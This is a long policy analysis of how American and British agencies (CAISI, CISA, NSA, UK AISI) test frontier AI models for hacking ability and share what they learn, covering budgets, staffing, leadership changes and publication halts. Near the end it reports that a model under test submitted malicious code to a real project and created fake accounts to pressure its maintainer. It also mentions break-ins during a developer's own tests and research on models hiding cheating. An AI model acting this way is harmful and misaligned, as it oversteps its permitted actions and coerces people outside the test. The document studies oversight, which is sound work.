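Outside testers can find something new by looking for different things than the developer does, even if they are no better at testing. UK AISI can consult the NCSC about how real networks are defended, and it has no product to sell. Its work with Irregular on token budgets also revealed a weakness in how the whole field tested models, which could have led both developers and governments to underestimate what models can do.

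What outsiders can find depends on what the developer lets them see. When UK AISI studied whether models' written reasoning revealed their cheating, it had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

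## Staff, money and computing power in government

An agency can have a model and permission to test it and still learn little because nobody on its staff knows how to get the best out of it. Such an agency lacks absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. They cited a study in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Similarly, firms that do their own research make better use of other people's.

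Mythos Preview's work on the cipher AES shows why testers' knowledge matters. A tester who did not know to keep pushing the model would probably have recorded a failure, and a manager who knew no more than the tester would have had no reason to doubt that result. Checking the attack took a different kind of knowledge, so an agency would need some people who know models and others who know ciphers, with enough shared knowledge to understand each other.

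Routine tests also take skill. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that testers have to experiment with scaffolds to bring out a model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. The overnight exploit by Anthropic's engineers suggests that prompting may be getting easier, but someone still has to know how to recognise a wrong result.

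Some organisations rely on a gatekeeper, a person or unit that follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a single gatekeeper may work badly when technology changes quickly and nobody knows in advance who will need the information. Even a good gatekeeper achieves little if colleagues lack the background to follow the explanation. CAISI is the US government's main gatekeeper for commercial AI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June directive took the model offline, but its results had little influence on the decision. The officials may not have understood the results, or they may have had other reasons to act.

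### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. UK AISI says it gets £66 million a year. In July 2026 Transformer reported that this was almost six times CAISI's funding and that AISI had more than three times the staff. AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That is about 57 times what it spends now.

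Proposals for CAISI's future budget range from $20 million to about $100 million a year.

| Annual budget | Who proposed it | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | The House science committee, in a bill it advanced in June 2026 | Roughly what CAISI does now, with small improvements |
| $27 million | The president, for fiscal year 2027 | About the minimum IFP thinks useful: basic tests of new models for the gravest risks |
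| $84 million | IFP | All the work on AI readiness in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| About $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, in July 2026 | The larger workload he expects as models improve |

The White House prepared its request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IFP based its estimate on conversations with testing organisations and on staffing at bodies like UK AISI. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, but Obernolte, a Republican, arrived at a similar figure.

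Some evidence suggests that the extra money makes a difference. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. However, CAISI may report its findings privately, and the administration had reportedly stopped it from publishing assessments. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, but these counts don't settle the question because one evaluation might take a day and another several months.

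In July 2026 the government was merging the parent department of Britain's institute into a larger one. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

CISA is a much larger organisation, but it has been shrinking. It lost at least 998 employees through resignations, layoffs and transfers in the first year of President Trump's second term, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In a memo of November 5, 2025, which Cybersecurity Dive obtained, acting director Madhu Gottumukkala wrote that about 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant. But early in 2026, less than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he said, "we have the staff that we need."

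His successor, Nick Andersen, announced in March that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people, which would replace about a third of those it had lost. In June the homeland security secretary told a House hearing that rebuilding would take roughly 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. Both plans appear in an August letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The White House proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by about $700 million. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* quotes lawmakers as writing that "little is known" about how the staff losses have affected the agency's services.

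Cohen and Levinthal described a trap they called lockout. An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start again. The longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up. CISA could fall into this trap, but the theory fits an agency less well than a firm. A firm sets its own research budget, whereas CISA's managers could see the danger and still have to wait for Congress and the White House to fund more staff.

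### Pay and security clearance

IFP expects CAISI to need researchers paid at or above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. With benefits and other costs, each would cost the government about $350,000 a year. Senior researchers would need salaries above the cap, which NIST can offer through its special hiring powers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, but he gave no figures. AI companies also pay partly in shares, so comparing salaries alone would understate the difference.

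Britain uses a technical allowance to pay above its civil service scale. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance makes up almost half of the salary at the top level. At 2026 exchange rates, £145,000 is close to the American cap, so pay probably doesn't explain why UK AISI has so many more staff than CAISI. A simpler explanation is that the British institute has the money for more posts.

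The advert also requires a security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. That could rule out a researcher who moved to London three years ago to work at Google DeepMind. The advert gives no waiting time for the clearance. If vetting took six months, then at the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold between a recruit's job offer and first day.

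### Computing power

IFP's $84 million estimate includes between $5 million and $6 million for computing, calculated as 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. In the same proportion, CAISI's current budget would include about $1 million for computing. Anthropic spent about a fifth of that on its HAWK and AES searches. With $1 million, CAISI could pay for about ten such searches a year across all the models it tests, unless developers let it use their models for free.

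Open-ended searches are the tests most likely to find something unexpected, but they cost far more than standard tests, so a small computing budget limits them most. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. It can run open-weight models such as Kimi K3 on them for as long as it likes. But it can't run a closed model there unless the developer hands over the weights, so Britain can test Chinese open-weight models more independently than the best American ones.

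### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his Anthropic ties. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, so the accounts disagree about whether he had started the job. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

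His replacement, Chris Fall, had not come from an AI company. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned on July 20 after three months. Mills reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had been temporary from the start, but the department's April statement called Fall CAISI's next director and mentioned no time limit.

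In an August 13 letter to the commerce secretary, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna first wrote that Fall had resigned, then cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns (Khanna, 2026). The letter contains no other evidence that anyone forced Fall out, so resignation is the better-supported account.

Arvind Raman took over as acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. He was a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks. In early September, ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) mentioned Raman's acting role but no permanent director.

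The people who know frontier models best have mostly worked for the companies that CAISI has to judge. Burns presumably knew how two of the leading developers train and test their models, which few other candidates would have known. A former employee, though, may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Burns could have sold any shares, but stepping aside from decisions about his former employers would have prevented him from overseeing tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

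The administration seems to have objected to Burns mainly because it was in a dispute with the company he used to work for, rather than because of the usual worry that a regulator will be too kind to a former employer. Researchers at other companies might conclude that a job at CAISI would last only as long as their old employer stayed in favour, and decide not to apply.

UK AISI mostly puts people from AI companies in charge of the science and chooses its directors from elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. A letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026) shows that Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September 2026. CAISI has a similar arrangement below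 director level, as its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI.

This lets experts work on the tests while someone with fewer ties to the companies makes the final decisions. A scientist could still go easy on a former employer when designing a test. Choosing the tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's model, makes that harder.

### New recruits and borrowed experts

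Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the federal personnel office until the start of August, 60 days, to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the government through the US Tech Force, a programme for recruiting technologists. There are no public figures on how many people have joined this way or whether any of them test models.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the shortage of AI talent to slow hiring, low pay and jobs with little prestige. The order's new route could speed up hiring, but it doesn't address pay. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", which suits those who don't want a career in government. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that new technical staff take considerable time to fit into an organisation. A specialist who needed six months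 to learn how an agency works would spend a quarter of a two-year tour doing so.

Agencies can also borrow staff from one another, or from universities and other outside bodies. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that would not be enough even for its minimum version of CAISI. A loan between agencies does not increase the number of experts in government. A secondment from an AI company would add one, but that person would have the same conflict of interest as a former employee.

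The evidence on contractors is mixed. UK AISI's joint work with Irregular showed that tests with the usual limits on computing power understated what models could do, so an outside firm can improve a government's tests. But UK AISI had its own researchers working with the firm. Anthropic and its contractor took months to notice the open internet connection in their tests, and an agency with few specialists would be even less likely to catch such a mistake. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity from consultants, because outsiders don't know a firm's particular needs and routines, many of which are unwritten.

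CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes a new organisation, perhaps a federally funded research centre, that could study developers' training data, algorithms and weights. This would be far more access than CAISI's public agreements describe. Such centres can pay more than the civil service, and they keep their staff when administrations change. The idea is untested, and developers would have to agree to give the centre access or Congress would have to compel them. CSIS observes that almost all the technical experts work in the private sector. At first, the centre might mostly compete with CAISI for the same few people.

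The quickest remedy is to bring in the developer's own engineers, as the NSA has reportedly done with Anthropic's. They already know how the model behaves, but no public evidence shows how much they have improved the agency's results. When they leave, the NSA will lose their knowledge unless its staff have learned from them. The NSA's hackers are well placed to learn because they already understand exploits, but an agency with nobody to train would probably retain less of what the engineers know.

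Paying for permanent posts has the clearest record of these approaches. Britain set up its institute in 2023, and three years later it had more than 100 technical staff, whose tests developers cite in their own documents. Funding may not fully explain this success, since the institute also had the prime minister's support and early access to models.

### Whether the NSA's experts are enough

The NSA already has skilled hackers and a large classified budget, so building up CAISI and CISA might seem wasteful. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which is critical of the administration, notes that the NSA has largely escaped steep cuts, although it lost senior leaders in what the Center calls a politically motivated purge. Specialists in this field are scarce, and putting them in one place would let them learn from each other. One strong agency may well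 be enough to measure how well a model can attack a network.

But defending civilian networks also requires people outside the NSA. If the NSA learned that a new model could break into the control systems that water companies use, it might be unable to explain how without revealing its own methods. Someone at CISA would have to understand the warning, work out which equipment was at risk and help thousands of small utilities fix it. If CISA had too few people who could do that, even a timely warning might be of little use to the utilities.

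CISA also shares responsibility for the classified benchmark under the executive order. Its staff will find it hard to question the NSA's choice of tests if they have never run such tests. The Brennan Center points out that the order doesn't explain how either agency will get the staff or money for the work.

The civilian side costs little compared with other security spending. IFP's $84 million figure for CAISI is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Rebuilding CISA would cost far more, but the NSA's budget can't substitute for that spending unless the NSA also takes over helping hospitals, banks and water companies protect themselves.

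## Which parts of the United States government know

By mid-April 2026, some US government officials knew about Mythos Preview. In June, some of the people who run the government's networks were still complaining that the White House had told them almost nothing.

### What it means for a state to know something

A state can know something in a weak sense if a single official knows it, but for most purposes the officials making the decision need to know it too. If several offices must carry out the decision, they also have to pool what they know so that they can act together.

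Suppose the NSA has found that a new model can break into a certain industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves, and CISA knows that 40 water companies use that controller. The NSA doesn't know who uses it, and CISA doesn't know that the model can break into it. The agencies would have to combine what they know to learn that the 40 companies are in danger.

Nobody in the government knows this yet, but it follows from what the two offices know between them. This is called distributed knowledge. It easily goes unused, because neither office can tell from its own information that the other has the rest.

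Now suppose the NSA emails CISA about the controller. Once an analyst reads the message, CISA knows about the danger. But the NSA can't be sure that anyone has read it, so it might spend a week preparing its own warning, or wrongly assume that CISA is dealing with the problem. Common knowledge removes this doubt. A fact is common knowledge between two offices if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A meeting where everyone hears the same briefing comes close to establishing common knowledge. An exchange of emails can't fully establish it, because whoever sends the last reply can't be sure that it arrived.

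Governments can often manage without common knowledge. The water companies are safer as soon as CISA reads the message, whatever the NSA believes about it. But offices need something closer to common knowledge when they have to act together, for example to fix a flaw across the government before anyone announces it.

Pooling information also gets harder as the number of offices grows. Six offices that share information in pairs need 15 links, and 100 offices need 4,950. If one central office collects and passes on what the others know, each of them needs only one link. ONCD, the White House cyber office, is the natural centre for American cyber policy, so what the other offices know depends heavily on whether ONCD passes on what it learns.

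### Who had what between February and July

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made Mythos Preview available outside the company, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After that, some offices learned about the Mythos models much faster than others.

| Office | Briefing | Use of a Mythos model | Test results |
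|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Date unknown | Mythos Preview by April 21; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 around June 19 | Its own, by June 11 at the latest |
| US Cyber Command | Unknown | Unknown | Its commander also heads the NSA, so he could see the NSA's |
| CISA | By early April | Full access to Mythos Preview from about June 10 | Probably its own, from searches of government code reported on July 6 |
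| CAISI | By early April | Reportedly testing Mythos Preview by April 21 | Its own |
| White House | By April 17, when senior officials met Anthropic's chief executive | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other civilian agencies | Early May, for chief information officers | NASA reportedly from April; many others still had none in June | Unknown |
| Congress | Senator Warner heard from General Rudd by June 11 | Unknown | Second-hand, in Warner's case |

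If the press reports that the court cites are right, the space agency had the model nearly two months before the agency that defends civilian networks. The entries for Cyber Command are almost blank, although it is the office that would use such a model for attacks in wartime. General Rudd could take what he learned at the NSA to Cyber Command, but his planners there would still need to know how to use it.

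Congress had the least direct knowledge. An official later said that Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had misunderstood what Rudd told him about the exercise on classified systems. If the official is right, even a senator with unusually good access got a wrong idea of the model, because he was relying on a conversation and had no test report.

### The supply chain designation

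On February 24, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to argue about the terms for using Claude. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

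Amodei publicly refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards. The law he relied on defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 guidance attributes this risk to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

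Civilian agencies also acted quickly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, ordered firewall blocks to keep all department staff from using Anthropic's tools. Several Commerce Department offices removed the company's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude in a top-secret environment, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders covered those tests. If they did, a dispute over weapons and surveillance deprived the government of one of its best arrangements for learning what Claude could do.

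A federal judge in California suspended the ban and the designation on March 26, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8, the day after the announcement, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts had therefore left civilian agencies free to use the model, while the Pentagon still officially regarded Anthropic as a threat.

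The NSA's use of Mythos Preview in April may not have been an act of defiance against the Defense Department, to which it belongs, although it looked like one. A March 5 memo gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so they could have kept using them until the start of September. But officials presumably intended the delay for products already in use, and Mythos Preview was new. The department's negotiator had also kept talking to Anthropic. On March 4, the day the company received formal notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

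The two courts later reached opposite conclusions under the two laws. On August 27 the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

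The majority fears an information asymmetry, because a developer could in principle build a hidden defect into a model before delivering it and only the developer would know. The California case mostly settled a different worry, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Anthropic can't alter such a model, shut it off or see the prompts that staff type into it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Tests can miss a well-hidden defect, so the majority's concern remains. But the government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than any other company's model, which left the question of whether officials trusted Anthropic.

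### CISA's wait and the missing guidance

No official has explained publicly why CISA waited about nine weeks for Mythos Preview. The firewall blocks at Homeland Security may have contributed, although a court had suspended the ban that led to them by the time of the announcement. Commerce had also removed Anthropic's products, but CAISI still tested the model. Mills could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA caused the delay. She reported in April that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, and that the Treasury was also negotiating.

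In early June, a White House official told Nextgov/FCW that CISA's access to Mythos was "imminent" after a few weeks of discussions (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). Anthropic had already briefed CISA, so by then at least part of the delay seems to have come from within the government.

Other agencies had the same trouble. Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five anonymous people who described frustration among federal chief information officers, the officials who run their agencies' computer systems. Some officers wanted to know how to scan their networks with Mythos, and others why they couldn't have it. One person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. The same person said ONCD had largely stopped technology leaders from making their own decisions about models,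 while spending much of its energy on talks with industry. Another said nobody had briefed them.

Anthropic held briefings for chief information officers in early May, so the second complaint may refer only to the White House, or the speaker's office may have missed the briefings. A private company was explaining to federal officials what its product meant for their networks because no office in their own government had done so. If the account of a prohibition is accurate, ONCD had also limited the agencies' main alternative source of information.

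The complaints come from people with a grievance, and ONCD did not respond to them. One of the five, who was more cautious, said that ONCD had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that agencies' concerns varied with the maturity of their security. This person called Mythos "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. An office that already has a long list of unrepaired flaws might gain little from finding more. Several chief information officers had apparently reached a similar conclusion and were working with companies to install fixes faster instead of waiting for the model. Even so, an agency that expects thousands of new flaws will plan its repairs differently from one that expects a few dozen, and it can prepare for them without having the model.

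CISA would normally help the White House answer these questions. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early calls with industry about the new models but had little influence, according to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". CISA also had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

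A source in the same article said that the cuts had also made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to tell about threats. A bank that sees an unusual attack may have evidence of what criminals can now do with a model, and the government can't pool that evidence if the bank doesn't know whom to call. Some experts doubt that CISA was very effective at protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its old role might not fully solve the problem.

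CISA seems to have started using the model within weeks of getting it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, relays a July 6 Reuters report, based on three anonymous sources, that CISA was searching the government's code repositories for flaws that spies or criminals could use. This makes it harder to argue that CISA had no use for earlier access. There is no public account of how many flaws CISA found or whether the agencies that own the code fixed them.

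### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Two days after CISA got Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 for everyone. One anonymous source told Defense One that some NSA analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose Mythos 5. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

A US official gave Shashank Joshi of The Economist a more specific explanation, saying that the NSA's red teams lost Mythos when their permission to use it through Project Glasswing lapsed. If so, the NSA's testers had relied on Anthropic's programme for outside partners. An agency with its own contract might have kept the model, but it would still have depended on Anthropic's willingness to continue supplying it.

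On the following Monday the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States, warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months. Part of the US government was therefore warning the world about these models just after the Commerce Department had cut off some of the people studying them. Nothing suggests that the department meant to do so.

The directive may have been based on information that other offices lacked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. That would be a much stronger reason for haste than the jailbreak Amazon had reported, which was the focus of the security experts who criticized the directive. The report of this suspicion rests on one anonymous source.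 If the suspicion was sound, it probably came from an intelligence agency, possibly the NSA, in which case the agency's warning may have led to its own analysts losing access to the model.

By late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Anthropic was working with the government on the risks, and a group of approved "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. GovConWire reported that the department did not say how many partners there were or how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA's red teams were among them.

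### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI publishes less than it used to. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had ordered CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

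The pause was supposed to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409 and its plan for a classified benchmark. It came amid worry that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. When asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

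Some administration officials disagreed, telling the newspaper that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross's office gained influence under the order, so the halt may have had as much to do with which office would speak for the government as with security. Both motives could have contributed, and anonymous officials on the losing side had reason to stress the competition between offices.

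Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter, which cites the Journal's article as its evidence for the halt. Budd supported the administration's aims, praised the NSA's expertise, and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown businesses which security weaknesses to avoid. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible and sent copies of the letter to General Rudd and three cabinet secretaries.

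The halt was partial, since CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. That report may have been an exception because it concerned a foreign model or because Britain was involved. CAISI also kept some standing inside the government, and CyberScoop reported that month that the White House had elevated CAISI's work on evaluating frontier models.

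But the pause, as officials had called it, was still in force in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two anonymous former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let political appointees soften or bury findings. Supporters think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The arrangement would also put the people who test models in closer contact with the people who make decisions about them. Lack of such contact was the weak point in June, when CAISI's results had little effect on the directive against Anthropic.

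### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Published test results can help attackers. They can show a foreign intelligence service which company's model is worth stealing, and reveal what the government can measure and therefore what it might miss. Attackers can also learn from them how to use models better. For example, the British institute and Irregular reported that models do much more with larger computing budgets, and criminals could learn from that as easily as testers could.

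These dangers are greatest for unreleased models and for details of method. They are much smaller for scores on a model that anyone can buy or download, because an attacker can try it. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the share of hacking exercises the model solved and compared it with other models, but contained no working attack on a real system. The British institute kept publishing results for leading American models throughout the year, including Mythos Preview, so CAISI kept little secret by publishing nothing about the same models.

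Secrecy could still help officials learn more about models, a benefit the reported reasons leave out. Developers give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expects an embarrassing public report may offer less. This is a good reason to let companies see a report and correct mistakes in it before publication, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since developers have continued to work with the British institute, which does publish.

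The halt hurts people without a security clearance most. An independent estimate of what a model finds could help a chief information officer decide whether to fight for access to it, or help a hospital decide how quickly to install fixes. Both can read the developer's announcement, but the developer is also selling the model. Officials at other agencies may hear CAISI's findings in private meetings, if they know that the findings exist and whom to ask. A public report reaches people its writers have never heard of. This was missing in the controller example, where neither office knew that the other had something it needed.

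Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, so they can still learn CAISI's results after publication ended. But they have to ask for them, and Budd's letter and the questions in August suggest that some members did not know why the reports had stopped. Congress was considering CAISI's future budget at the same time, and legislators who see no results may conclude that the centre produces none.

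On balance, the case for secrecy is strong for working methods and unreleased models, but weak for scores on models already on sale. Officials could publish the scores after a model's release and restrict the rest to people with clearances. The blanket halt reported in June applied to both.

### When offices disagree

Anthropic was unusually forthcoming about Mythos Preview. It briefed officials before the launch, held more briefings when agencies heard nothing from the White House, and gave the model to some government partners. But CISA had no access to it throughout the spring, many chief information officers had no guidance, and some NSA analysts lost access to a newer version because of another department's order. For those offices, disputes within the government had much the same effect as secrecy by the developer would have had.

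The comparison is limited because, if a developer hides a model's abilities, nobody in the government may have the facts, and agencies can't get them by cooperating with each other. In April the NSA and CAISI already had the facts and could have shared them in a single meeting. The NSA also seems to have had some version of Mythos throughout. The disputes mostly delayed the spread of this knowledge, although nine weeks is a long delay when a newer model arrives before it ends.

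Unlike a simple delay, a dispute also discourages officials from dealing with a company. An official who has seen the government blacklist a company in February, negotiate with it in April and restrict its models in June has good reason to avoid it altogether, even without an order. The firewall blocks and cancelled contracts of early March show how quickly agencies complied, in some cases within hours of a social media post.

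Giving several offices a formal say may not be enough to pool what they know. CISA has a say in the classified benchmark, but the Brennan Center notes that the agency has lost nearly all its senior career officials, so its knowledge of civilian networks may never inform the tests.

This account relies on the public record. The NSA may have sent CISA its findings in April over a classified network, in which case CISA knew a good deal about what the model could do despite having less time with it than it wanted. General Rudd may have given the intelligence committees a full report that Warner summarized in one sentence. Cyber Command may have had Mythos from the start. None of this would have left a public trace, and the officials who complained to reporters may not have known about it either.

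## What other governments can know

A foreign government that wants to learn about an American model depends on the developer and on Washington, which can decide what the developer shares abroad. American developers have let Britain's testing institute examine models before release. Most countries have neither frontier developers nor early access, so their officials usually first see a new model when customers do. China has its own developers, and its officials may know things about Chinese models that nobody in Washington knows, but they have to learn about American models by using them or by spying.

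### Britain and the request to test in America first

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026, it had not given the model to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic gave no reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). UK AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions about five weeks earlier, so an outsider could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic withheld the new model because that report had embarrassed it.

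On September 24, Politico reported a different explanation, that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The story relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

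The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If Anthropic had never left the institute out before September, either the policy was new or earlier American reviews had finished early enough for the British to test before release too.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Anthropic is clearly known to have held back. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on September 22, but the other accounts don't name these models. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico but seemed to be complying, since it had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations when it announced the model and had promised to work with the government on wider access. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether the company withheld anything.

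The administration soon reversed the restriction, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither article mentions whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1. In December it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. Only OpenAI could have switched them off, so the institute must have been working with OpenAI again by then.

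### When the more experienced tester comes second

Washington had a reasonable case for going first. A state that learns of a dangerous ability first can repair its own networks, and every additional organisation that holds a model could leak it. UK AISI had also just shown that testing itself can be dangerous. In its July tests, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm and has since tightened its monitoring and the barriers around its tests.

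But the same incident is a good argument for giving the British early access to models. UK AISI caught the behaviour itself and in October published a study of why the model did it. Anthropic had taken months to notice the break-ins during its own tests. An administration worried about American systems would want to hear about this kind of behaviour before a model's release.

In May the columnist Parmy Olson had gone further, arguing in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (2026) that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. That was one writer's opinion, but the British institute is by far the larger of the two testers.

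The order of testing matters more if the developer doesn't wait for the second tester. Suppose a model has a serious weakness, and in 30 days CAISI has a 50% chance of finding it and UK AISI a 60% chance. If both test at once and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. If UK AISI has to wait until CAISI finishes and the developer releases the model after 30 days, the chance of finding the weakness before release falls to 50%. The loss is smaller if the two institutes use similar tests, because they would then tend to miss the same things. The developer could wait another 30 days for UK AISI, but the administration had already shortened its own testing window to avoid delaying releases.

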